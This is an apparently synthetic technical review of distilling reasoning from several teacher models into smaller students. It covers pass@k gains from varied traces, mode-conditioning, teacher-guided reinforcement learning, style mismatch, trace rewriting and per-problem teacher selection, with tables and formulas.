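Suppose a test has two problems. One student model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Another, trained on more varied solutions, solves each 25% of the time.

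| Student | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reliable method | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Several less reliable methods | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The second student does worse with one attempt but much better with four. The first student gains little from extra attempts at the first problem, which it already solves reliably, and nothing from extra attempts at a problem it never solves.

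*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) reports a small difference of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500. The student averaged 70.6% per attempt after training on its own traces and 69.4% after training on a teacher's. At pass@64, the teacher's traces led by 96.0% to 95.3%. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the teacher's traces also led at pass@8.

A higher pass@k is useful when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. It does little for a user who reads only one answer.

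It can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, however. Common methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reward those that do better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the student learns nothing from that problem. The chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

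A student that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, but it never produces a mixed group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers. A student that solves each problem half the time has the same accuracy, but 99% of its groups are mixed when *G* is 8.

Zhang and colleagues counted how many of 64 mathematics problems produced mixed groups before reinforcement learning began. The student trained on varied traces produced them on 35 problems and the student trained on similar traces on 30, although the first had slightly lower average accuracy. Before any fine-tuning, the student produced them on 33. A difference of five problems is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that variety helps by letting the student solve more problems at least some of the time.

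### Students that settle on one method

A student trained on two teachers that solve problems differently could in principle alternate between their methods. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) tested whether students do this in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 10, 10, 4 and 6 and a target of 16, one solution is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6.

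The researchers used two search programs as "teachers". Depth-first search follows one line of calculation as far as it goes before backing up, while breadth-first search explores many lines a step at a time. Each program used rules of thumb to skip unpromising lines, so each solved some puzzles that the other missed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 97,000 depth-first solutions and 65,000 breadth-first ones.

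When sampled repeatedly on the same puzzle, a student often used one method almost every time. The favoured method varied from puzzle to puzzle, so a student could look balanced over the whole test while heavily favouring one method on most puzzles. Training on equal numbers of solutions from the two programs reduced the imbalance but left many puzzles with a heavily favoured method, and it didn't improve pass@k. Larger students had the same problem.

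### What an even split gains

Wu and colleagues' remedy, mode-conditioning, makes the student use each method for half of its attempts. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two methods' success rates on a particular problem. With *k* attempts divided evenly, the chance of at least one success is

$$P_{\text{split}} = 1-(1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}$$

An ordinary student instead uses the first method with some probability *w* on each attempt, which gives

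$$P_{\text{mix}}(w) = 1-\bigl(1-wp_1-(1-w)p_2\bigr)^k$$

If *w* varies but averages one half, then

$$P_{\text{split}} \;\ge\; P_{\text{mix}}(\tfrac12) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[P_{\text{mix}}(w)\bigr]$$

The first inequality holds because the geometric mean of the two failure rates is never larger than their ordinary average. It is strict whenever the methods' success rates differ. The second holds because $P_{\text{mix}}$ is a concave function of *w*, so a student loses more by favouring the wrong method than it gains by favouring the right one by the same amount.

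Suppose one method succeeds 40% of the time on a problem, the other never works, and the student has four attempts.

- **An even split** gives two attempts to the useful method, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.
- **A balanced mixture** picks a method at random for each attempt. Each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, which gives 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.
- **A student that settles at random** uses one method for all four attempts. Half the time it has the useful method and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87, and half the time it has no chance, for an average of 0.435.

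The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Even split | Balanced mixture | Settles at random | Always the right method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The even split is never far ahead of the balanced mixture, and with 16 attempts the two are almost equal. The even split's lead over the student that settles keeps growing with more attempts, because they don't help a student that has settled on the wrong method. Splitting the attempts therefore mainly protects against settling.

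The split also hurts when the student has a good idea of which method to use. Always using the right one would give 0.87 with four attempts, compared with 0.64 for the split, so a student that settled on the right method in more than about 74% of such cases would do better without the split. The inequality excludes this case by assuming that *w* averages one half whichever method is better, so the gain depends on the student not knowing which method suits the problem.

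### Labelling the teachers

Wu and colleagues tried two ways to control the solution method. In the first, they trained a separate student on each method's solutions, keeping the total data and computation the same as before. In the second, they trained a single student with a label in front of each solution, then used each label for half of the attempts.

On 500 ordinary Countdown puzzles, the separate students raised pass@1024 by up to 8% over plain mixing, while pass@1 stayed about the same or fell slightly. The gain reached 20% on puzzles selected because one of the search programs almost always failed on them. Labels also beat plain mixing for most student sizes.

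Two separate students might do better than one simply because they make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested this by also dividing the solutions at random and training a student on each half. The Merge-of-Thought experiments had no control of this kind. Dividing at random sometimes helped, but it never did better than dividing the solutions by method.

They then replaced the search programs with real teachers. In the first test, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B supplied solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics dataset. The students were Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. On MATH500, plain mixing at best matched the better single teacher, and sometimes did worse. Labelling each trace with its teacher and sampling equally from the two labels improved pass@k for both families, by up to 10% for the smallest Qwen student and 15% for the 7-billion-parameter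 OLMo student. Labels generally did better than separate students here, unlike on Countdown, probably because the two teachers' traces share a lot of mathematics, which a single student can learn from both.

The second test used long traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and AIME 2025 as the benchmark. Plain mixing again failed to beat the better teacher. The student trained with labels matched the pass@1024 of plain mixing in 256 attempts. It also solved problems that the student trained on the plain mix hadn't solved in 1,024 attempts. In runs with 5,000 to 20,000 training examples, labels always helped, and they helped most with the smallest set.

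The fourfold saving in attempts may overstate the improvement. Pass@k rises very slowly after hundreds of attempts, so solving one more problem on a test as short as AIME can be equivalent to a large saving in attempts. Still, the comparison with plain mixing is unusually clean because both students can train on the same traces. It suggests that the disappointing results of plain mixing come partly from how developers sample the student afterwards. A developer who wants only one answer per problem has less reason to add labels, since nearly all the evidence for them concerns repeated attempts.

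### Recovering lost labels

Many public datasets don't record which teacher wrote each trace. Wu and colleagues found that they could often reconstruct this from the way each trace would change a student. For every trace *y* and problem *x*, they calculated the gradient

$$g(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which gives the direction in which training on that trace would push the student's weights θ. They compressed these very long lists of numbers with a random projection and sorted them into clusters.

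On the mixture of R1 and GPT-OSS traces, the clusters matched the true teachers with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of a cluster's traces that come from the matching teacher with the share of that teacher's traces that are in the cluster. Students trained with cluster labels performed almost the same as those trained with the true teacher labels. These two teachers write very differently, so they are easy to separate, and the clusters may reflect style more than method.

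The same procedure also helped on NuminaMath's own solutions, where there was no teacher to identify. Labelling the clusters improved pass@k on MATH500 by up to 10% over ordinary fine-tuning. The developer does not have to decide in advance what the methods are, but does have to compute a gradient for every trace.

### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a student's attempts on the solutions that already work best, which could erase the variety it learned from its teachers. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, some of that variety survived. After reinforcement learning, the mode-conditioned and ordinary students had the same pass@1 on MATH500, but the mode-conditioned students scored higher with two or more attempts. This was also true with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards pass@k directly.

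These results cover only the version with separate students. The researchers left out labels because a student might learn to ignore them during reinforcement learning unless it also received a reward for following them. A developer would therefore have to train and run two models to get this benefit.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single student trained on several teachers' traces also did better at pass@1 after reinforcement learning. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter students on traces from one to five teachers. The students with several teachers beat the single-teacher student in all 32 comparisons at pass@1 and in 27 of 32 at pass@64, but these comparisons aren't independent because they share the same few training runs. The two studies also test different things, since Wu and colleagues compare two ways of using the same traces, while Zhang and colleagues change the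 traces.

### Teachers as guides during reinforcement learning

Teachers can also help during reinforcement learning. In *More Than One Teacher*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2025) present AMPO, a method that uses teachers when the student fails every attempt at a problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

1. The student makes eight attempts at a problem.
2. If at least one is correct, training continues as usual.
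3. If all eight fail, AMPO replaces two of them with correct traces from a pool of teachers.
4. The student learns from the combined group, in which the teachers' traces are now the successful attempts.

To choose the two traces, AMPO gives the student each teacher's reasoning and measures how probable it then finds the correct answer. For a correct answer *y\** of |*y\**| tokens and a teacher's reasoning *z*, the score is

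$$r = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(y^*_i \mid z,\,y^*_{<i})\right)$$

A high score means the student can follow the reasoning to its conclusion. Choosing traces at random rather than by score lowered the average result on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.4 to 38.7. AMPO also weights each teacher's trace equally, whatever its length. Weighting every token equally instead lowered the average to 39.2.

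Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different pools of teachers. The "long" teachers are four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the "short" teachers are four models that write brief solutions.

| Guides | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 881 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0 | 1,430 |
| Four short teachers | 37.8 | 942 |
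| Four long teachers | 40.4 | 1,268 |
| Four long teachers and R1 | 39.8 | 1,378 |
| Four long and four short teachers | 39.6 | 1,205 |

Four small teachers with long reasoning traces beat the much larger R1 by 2.4 points, but AMPO replaced only one failed attempt when R1 was the sole teacher and two in the other cases. With one replacement, the four teachers scored 39.4, which cuts their lead to 1.4 points. Adding R1 or the teachers with short traces to these four slightly lowered the score.

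Guidance also widened the range of problems that the student could solve. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the guided student's pass@256 was clearly higher than the original model's, while that of a student trained without guides fell below it.

Yuan and colleagues report that AMPO beat unguided reinforcement learning by an average of 12.2 points on three benchmarks outside mathematics, but this average overstates its advantage. Almost all of the gain comes from GPQA Diamond, where the unguided student scored 5.1%. Random guessing on its four-option questions would give about 25%, so that student was probably failing to give its answers in the required format. On the other two benchmarks, AMPO led by less than a point.

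A simpler method did better in mathematics than AMPO alone. The researchers fine-tuned the student on 32,000 of the teachers' traces and then used ordinary reinforcement learning, which gave an average score of 42.7. Using AMPO for the second stage raised this only to 43.2. The main advantage of AMPO alone was shorter responses, which averaged 1,268 tokens, compared with about 3,300 for the simpler method. AMPO alone took 128 GPU-hours, compared with 88 for reinforcement learning without guides.

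## What happens when the teachers' styles do not match

Students copy their teachers' style closely, and this can lower their accuracy when the style is far from their own. There is good evidence for this when one teacher trains one student, but much less evidence that the styles of two teachers in the same pool interfere with each other.

### How closely students copy

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 of Kimi K3's traces to predict the products of chemical reactions. They counted phrases that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

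| | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 11.9 | 100% |
| Teacher's traces | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Trained student | 0.27 | 12.6% |

Two more rounds of training, on the student's own output, raised the rate only to 0.33.

These traces may not reflect how Kimi K3 normally reasons. The prompt included the correct product and specified a concise account under five fixed headings, and Aneesh and colleagues note that either of these could explain why the traces lack backtracking. The prompt used to collect traces can therefore shape the student's style as much as the choice of teacher.

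The trained student could imitate reconsideration, but doing so did not make it more accurate. When the prompt asked for alternatives, the student used more than twice as many backtracking phrases, but its accuracy stayed the same. When told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the student never learned when to revise because its training traces so rarely contained revisions, but they didn't test this by training a second student on traces with revisions.

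The same terse traces worked well for a larger student, Qwen3.8-27B, whose score rose from 26.3% to 79.0%. This was partly because it learned to finish its reasoning within 16,384 tokens, which only 41% of its attempts did before training.

### Why an unfamiliar style can cost accuracy

During training, the student predicts each token after the teacher's text, but when it answers a question it has to continue from its own. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, argue that small departures from the teacher's style therefore build up over a long trace, until the student reaches states that it never saw in training. Suppose the student has a chance ε of leaving the teacher's style at each step and never returns to it. In a trace of *T* steps, the expected number of steps in unfamiliar territory is

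$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}$$

With ε = 0.001, a 100-step trace has about 5 such steps on average, and a 200-step trace has about 19. This is a worst case because real students can recover, but it suggests why long reasoning would suffer most.

Unfamiliar wording can also damage what the student already knows. According to *Learning What to Imitate*, the most disruptive updates come from tokens where the student confidently predicted a different one. Giving those tokens less weight in the loss might help, but it can widen the gap between training and use, because the student still learns to continue reasoning from the teacher's phrases but no longer learns to write them.

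Experiments in 2026 with ordinary chat replies suggest that students keep much of the ability they seem to lose. Researchers trained several students on other models' replies to general questions and then tested them on mathematics. Some got much worse, and removing the mathematical questions from the training data made no difference. Qwen students lost accuracy even when the teacher was a stronger model. But scores on a multiple-choice test that needs only a one-token answer mostly held up.

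The researchers then briefly trained each damaged student on replies it had written before the experiment. These were also replies to general questions, yet they usually restored most of the lost accuracy in mathematics, which suggests that the first round of training had not erased the students' mathematical knowledge. Lists of three-digit numbers from the same teacher did much less harm, although they were harder for the students to predict, so high surprisal doesn't explain the damage well either. The recovery tests all used the same small Llama model as the teacher, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama student recovered less fully when the researchers trained all its weights.

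Reasoning traces can do similar damage. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming examples from GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS tends to open with "We need to", while Qwen3-8B opens with "Okay, let's see". The teacher scored 44.6% on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems. The student's score fell from 18.8% before training to 8.7% after it.

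The same teacher improved a weaker student, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 5.8% to 11.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had been trained more thoroughly and so had more ability to lose. This would also explain why so many students in earlier sections gained from foreign traces, since most of them started as base models or ordinary chat models. The students in the Merge-of-Thought experiments could already reason, and they did lose accuracy when trained on R1's traces.

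Style may not be the only cause of Qwen3-8B's drop in performance. GPT-OSS's traces for these problems were much longer than the student's own, and Huang and colleagues limited the student's reasoning to 40,000 tokens in the tests, so some of its failures may be unfinished answers.

### Small students and long traces

Small students handle length worse than any other part of style. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and, separately, traces from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher with traces from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

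| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short traces worked better for students of up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces worked better from 7 billion up. The Llama students followed the same pattern, with the switch occurring between 3 and 8 billion. Teacher size mattered less, and the smaller teacher had a clear advantage only for the smallest students.

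Long traces hurt Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, much less than they hurt the general model of the same size. A small student may therefore fail with long traces partly because the mathematics in them is too hard for it. But the words whose ranking changed most during training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

### A clash between two teachers

Two teachers' styles could clash with each other even if each teacher suited the student well alone. Comparing scores can help distinguish this problem from the mismatch between teacher and student discussed so far. If only the mismatch with the student matters, a student trained on a mixture of two teachers' traces should usually score between students trained on each teacher's traces alone. If the teachers' styles clash, it should score below both.

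Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a set that was half GPT-OSS's output and half Qwen3-8B's own. On five of eight tests, the model scored between a version trained only on GPT-OSS's output and one trained only on selected answers of its own. It scored below both on the other three, but by a wide margin only on AIME 2025, with 61.6% against 66.5% and 66.8%. The training data was all programming, so a drop in mathematics is a side effect, and one large drop in eight tests is weak evidence that the two styles clash.

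Li, Yue and colleagues found that students trained on a mixture of traces scored higher than students trained on either kind alone. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9, compared with 40.3 for long traces alone and 43.4 for short ones. Mixing traces from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 for the large teacher alone and 39.4 for the small one. Both mixtures also improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, by about 2 points. The ratio was the best of several they tried on the Qwen student, so that student's results are somewhat inflated.

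The right ratio of long to short traces may be hard to guess for a new student. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small students got sharply worse with even a little long-trace data. *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning Eliciting Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter student did better with a mixture of long and short traces than with long ones alone. In that mixture, each kind of trace had its own instruction about how much to think, which may have kept the two styles separate.

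The Falcon-H1R report still has the most direct claim of a clash. In it, Chaabane and colleagues blamed conflicting styles for a loss but gave no figures. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would keep the reasoning fixed and change only the style. For example, a developer could rewrite a set of traces in a second style, then compare a half-and-half mixture with each version on its own.

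The student's traces could also reveal a clash. The student might switch style partway through a trace, which a developer could detect by cutting traces into passages and having a classifier match each one to a teacher. Trace length might also vary erratically from one attempt to the next. A student that has learned both a terse style and a wordy one will normally produce two clusters of lengths, but traces that open tersely and then run on to the length limit are worrying. The student might also mix formats, for example by giving the answer in one teacher's layout inside another's.

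Students with a single teacher can show some of the same symptoms. After training on Kimi K3's traces alone, the chemistry student left its reasoning section unclosed in 16% of responses, and a scorer that ignored answers inside that section would have cut its accuracy from 31.0% to 26.2%. The developer therefore needs to compare the pooled student with students trained on each teacher separately.

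### Ways to reduce the mismatch

The easiest remedy is to put every trace into one template, with the same markers, the same place for the final answer and the same notation. This can remove differences that a human reader would hardly notice. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to repair a student's solutions with as few changes as possible. GPT-5.2 also changed the spacing around mathematical commands, enough that a different token became the most common in the dataset. A short script can standardize this spacing.

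A template doesn't change how the reasoning is worded, and asking the teacher to change it may not work. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-OSS a sample response from the student, Qwen3-8B, and told it to write in that style. Its final answers looked very similar to the student's, but training on its output still severely damaged the student's performance. They suspect that a prompt has less control over a long reasoning trace than over the answer that follows.

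They had much better results when the teacher and the student wrote each trace together. Their method, TESSY, works as follows.

1. The student starts the trace, writing up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", give way to problem-solving, and discards everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues with the problem-solving, and a second classifier cuts its text where connecting phrases begin again.
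4. The two models alternate until the reasoning ends, and the student writes the final answer.

GPT-OSS wrote about 78% of the tokens. The table compares this method with simpler ones for Qwen3-8B. LiveCodeBench-Pro is another set of competition programming problems.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| Teacher's trace and answer | 22.10 | 8.73 |
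| The same, with a separate system prompt | 24.65 | 14.01 |
| Student's own responses, best of five | 26.06 | 18.32 |
| Teacher's trace, student's answer | 24.36 | 12.50 |
| Joint trace, teacher's answer | 24.36 | 11.85 |
| Joint trace, student's answer (TESSY) | 36.69 | 25.43 |

(The paper's text attaches the system prompt's gains to the opposite benchmarks, but they match its own scores only in this order.)

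Joint writing worked only when the student also wrote the final answer. When the teacher wrote it, the student scored lower on both tests than it had before training. Using a separate system prompt to mark the new data as different from what the student saw before recovered about half of the loss on OJBench and most of it on LiveCodeBench-Pro. The prompt takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying first.

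TESSY's traces were also about 7,600 tokens shorter than GPT-OSS's on average, so part of its advantage may come from finishing within the limit. The method helped less when the teacher's style was already close to the student's. With a large Qwen3 teacher, TESSY's traces beat the teacher's own by only 1.1 points on OJBench. The traces also have to be made separately for each student. Qwen3-8B scored 1.9 points lower on OJBench when Qwen3-30B-A3B took the student's role in writing them.

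Another approach is to discard the teacher's trace and write a new one that leads to the same answer. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a Qwen model to reconstruct Qwen-style reasoning from a question and its answer, and a second model to tell the results from real Qwen traces. The first model then wrote new reasoning for 5,000 coding examples from Anthropic's Fable 5. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on this new reasoning scored 68.3% on HumanEval+, a programming test, compared with 64.6% when trained on Fable 5's own reasoning. On MBPP+, a similar test, it scored 59.5%, compared with 52.4%.

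The first gap is six problems, and each result comes from one training run. The student trained on the original traces swung from 66.5% to 33.5% and back to 64.6% on HumanEval+ during training, so its score depends heavily on when training stops. A familiar style wasn't enough on its own. A student trained on reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, the model whose style Wang was imitating, scored only 47.0% and 24.6%. Wang attributes the low scores to the weaker teacher.

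Another option is to have a stronger model edit the student's attempt. Li and colleagues do this in *Beyond the Answer* with REDIST, whose results on questions about several documents appeared earlier. They also had the stronger model write new traces without seeing the student's drafts.

| Traces | MuSiQue (training task) | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's drafts, selected but unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
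| New traces, written without the drafts | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Edited drafts (REDIST) | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

The edited drafts were 3 points better than the new traces on the training task and 20 points better on 2Wiki, so testing only on the training task would have missed most of the benefit.

Editing can also do harm if it changes the style. Qian and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on its own correct solutions, on GPT-5.2's repaired versions of them, and on solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. With a loss that puts unfamiliar text at a disadvantage by giving less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, the average scores were 37.1, 34.1 and 30.0 respectively. With the standard loss they were 22.7, 19.6 and 23.3, so GPT-5.2's own solutions scored slightly higher than the student's. The repaired versions did worse than the originals under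 both losses, but repairs that kept the student's style restored the benefit. The study used only problems that the student could already solve, where a teacher has the least to add.

### Whether rewriting removes the variety

Rewriting pooled traces can make them easier to learn from, but it can also remove the different methods that were the reason for pooling them. A rewrite could put Teacher A's solution to the odd-numbers problem in Teacher B's style and still keep Teacher A's method.

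> Okay, let me look for a pattern. 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². There are 50 odd numbers here, so the sum should be 50² = 2500.

However, if the rewriting model were given only the problem and the answer 2500, it might use pairing every time, and the three teachers' traces would become three versions of one solution. TraceForge has this weakness in principle, though with code the answer is a whole program, which determines much of the method. REDIST starts from the student's draft, so a teacher's alternative method may never enter the training set. Zhu and colleagues ask the teacher for several different corrections of a student's error but keep the one to whose first steps the student model assigns the highest probability, which probably favours familiar methods.

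TESSY should preserve more, because the teacher still writes the problem-solving steps. But the student writes phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", so it has some control over when the trace checks a result or tries another approach. It also usually decides when to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that variety in these patterns helped students after reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues measured how similar the traces' vocabulary was to Qwen3-8B's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Joint writing raised the figure from 0.85 to 0.96 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.85 to 0.90 for GPT-OSS. The wording converged, but we can't tell from these figures whether the methods did too.

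All four rewriting studies used one teacher at a time, so they don't show whether rewriting helps when traces come from several teachers. An alternative is to label each teacher's traces, which leaves the methods in them unchanged. In the chat experiments, a student was trained half on its own replies and half on another model's, with a different label for each. It kept its accuracy under its own label and lost accuracy only under the other. Labels can therefore protect the student's original style, but they don't help it reason better in the teacher's.

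A developer who rewrites a pool of traces can check a sample of problems before training. The developer can use Ju and colleagues' distance between step summaries, which largely ignores wording, to compare different teachers' solutions before and after the rewrite. If the distance falls to about the level of repeated samples from one teacher, the rewriting model needs each teacher's full trace and an instruction to keep that teacher's method.

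## Picking a teacher for each problem, or building one trace from several models

Instead of training on every trace, a developer with several teachers can keep one trace for each problem or have the teachers write one together. Picking the best trace for each problem clearly beats picking one at random, but it beats the best single teacher by only about a point. Joint writing has produced larger gains, though only in one study. Several large laboratories use the teachers only to grade the student's own attempts.

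### Generating every trace and keeping the best

The most direct method is to have every teacher solve every problem, score all the traces and keep the best one for each problem. Yang and colleagues scored traces by the rank-surprisal ratio, which favours traces whose tokens have low probability under the student model but still rank among its likely choices. Their 11 teachers had each solved 5,000 problems three times, giving 33 candidates per problem. The table compares students trained on 5,000 traces chosen in different ways.

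| Student | Random choice | Lowest surprisal | Judge model's favourite | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

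Choosing a teacher at random for each problem amounts to plain mixing with one trace per problem. Every student trained this way scored 0.4 to 1.3 points below its average across the 11 single teachers, so variety between teachers brought no visible benefit here. Students scored 6.4 to 8.4 points higher when teachers were chosen by the ratio than when they were chosen at random, and four of the five beat their best single-teacher result by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

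The best single teacher is a demanding standard, because finding it took a separate set of training runs for each of the 11 teachers. Using QwQ-32B for every problem would have scored 0.2 to 1.8 points below the selected traces, but it would have required 5,000 traces instead of 165,000. Scoring the traces takes little compute by comparison, at most 33 hours on one H100 at the speed that Yang and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter student.

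Selection therefore makes most sense when the traces already exist, as in a public dataset with several solutions per problem. The same traces can also serve several students, since only the scores depend on the student.

### Sending each problem to one teacher

A developer who can predict the best teacher from the problem alone can skip most of the generation. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this prediction with a method called PerSyn.

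1. Every teacher answers the same 2,500 sample prompts.
2. Each response gets a score for quality and a score for learnability.
3. A small model, the router, learns from these scores to predict which teacher will do best on a prompt.
4. The router assigns each remaining prompt to one teacher, and only that teacher answers it.

In mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For general instructions, it is a rating from a reward model, which is a model trained to judge responses. Learnability is the average log-probability that the student gives to the response's tokens. After putting both scores on a common scale across teachers, PerSyn combines them as

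$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{quality}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{learnability}}$$

The router is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that outputs a number $o_k$ for each teacher *k*. It trains on pairs of teachers, and its predicted chance that teacher B suits prompt *x* better than teacher A is

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(o_B-o_A)}}$$

Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and four teachers. Generating everything takes 40,000 traces. With a router, the teachers write 10,000 traces for the 2,500 sample prompts and then one for each of the 10,000 problems, which makes 20,000. If the sample prompts come from the same 10,000 problems, the developer can reuse their traces, and the total falls to 17,500. In general, with *N* problems, *K* teachers and *m* sample prompts from the same set, the two totals are

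$$NK \qquad\text{and}\qquad N + m(K-1)$$

The saving grows with the number of problems. For 100,000 problems and the same four teachers, generating everything takes 400,000 traces, while routing takes 107,500. The saving shrinks with the number of students, because each student needs its own router, which may choose different teachers. With 10,000 problems, every student can use the same sample traces, but each may need up to 7,500 new ones. Four students could therefore need 40,000 traces in total, the same number as generating everything.

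On general instructions, students trained on the router's choices scored within 0.7 points of students trained on the best-scoring response from all the teachers, and two of the five scored slightly higher.

Across six tests, the five students (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) averaged 2.7 to 5.6 points higher with PerSyn than with the strongest teacher. CAR, an earlier metric used to pick one suitable teacher for the whole dataset, is a fairer comparison. The students averaged 0.9 to 1.8 points higher with PerSyn than with CAR, though the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student did slightly better with CAR on MATH (58.1 against 57.8).

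In mathematics, the router sent few problems to the teachers that write long traces, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models. This is unsurprising, because small students handle long traces badly. But when the researchers gave those few problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct instead, that model solved only 7.4% of them, and the student's average score fell by 1.3%.

PerSyn's learnability score is equivalent to low surprisal, which was a poor way to choose traces in Yang and colleagues' comparison. When several teachers solve a mathematics problem, learnability decides between them, so the router probably favours traces that teach the student little. Replacing learnability with the rank-surprisal ratio would be easy to try.

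### Giving some teachers more weight

A developer can also keep every teacher's trace and let some count for more. COMPACT, which Cui and colleagues compared with Merge-of-Thought's weight averaging, uses three scores to set a weight for each teacher on each problem, and updates these weights as the student changes.

- **Adaptability** measures how much the trace raises the student's probability of the correct answer, mainly at words such as "therefore" and "wait".
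- **Consensus** measures how closely the trace resembles the other teachers' traces in the student's internal representation.
- **Difficulty** is the trace's average surprisal, and it counts against the teacher.

COMPACT combines these into one score $S_k$ per teacher and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top teacher. With τ = 1 and scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the four teachers get 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% of the weight.

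The gains in mathematics were small. On MATH500, COMPACT scored about half a point higher than the next best method for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama students. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, it scored 56.2, below the 58.1 of Committee, another multi-teacher method. The clearest gain was on GPQA Diamond, where COMPACT raised the larger Qwen student's score from 30.3 to 46.4, while the next best method reached 37.9. The Llama student's score on that test rose from 21.7 to 27.3, slightly above the 25 or so expected from guessing.

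Cui and colleagues also removed each score in turn. Without the adaptability score, the smallest student learned almost entirely from the two general-purpose teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from the two reasoning models. Its performance outside mathematics fell by almost 10%.

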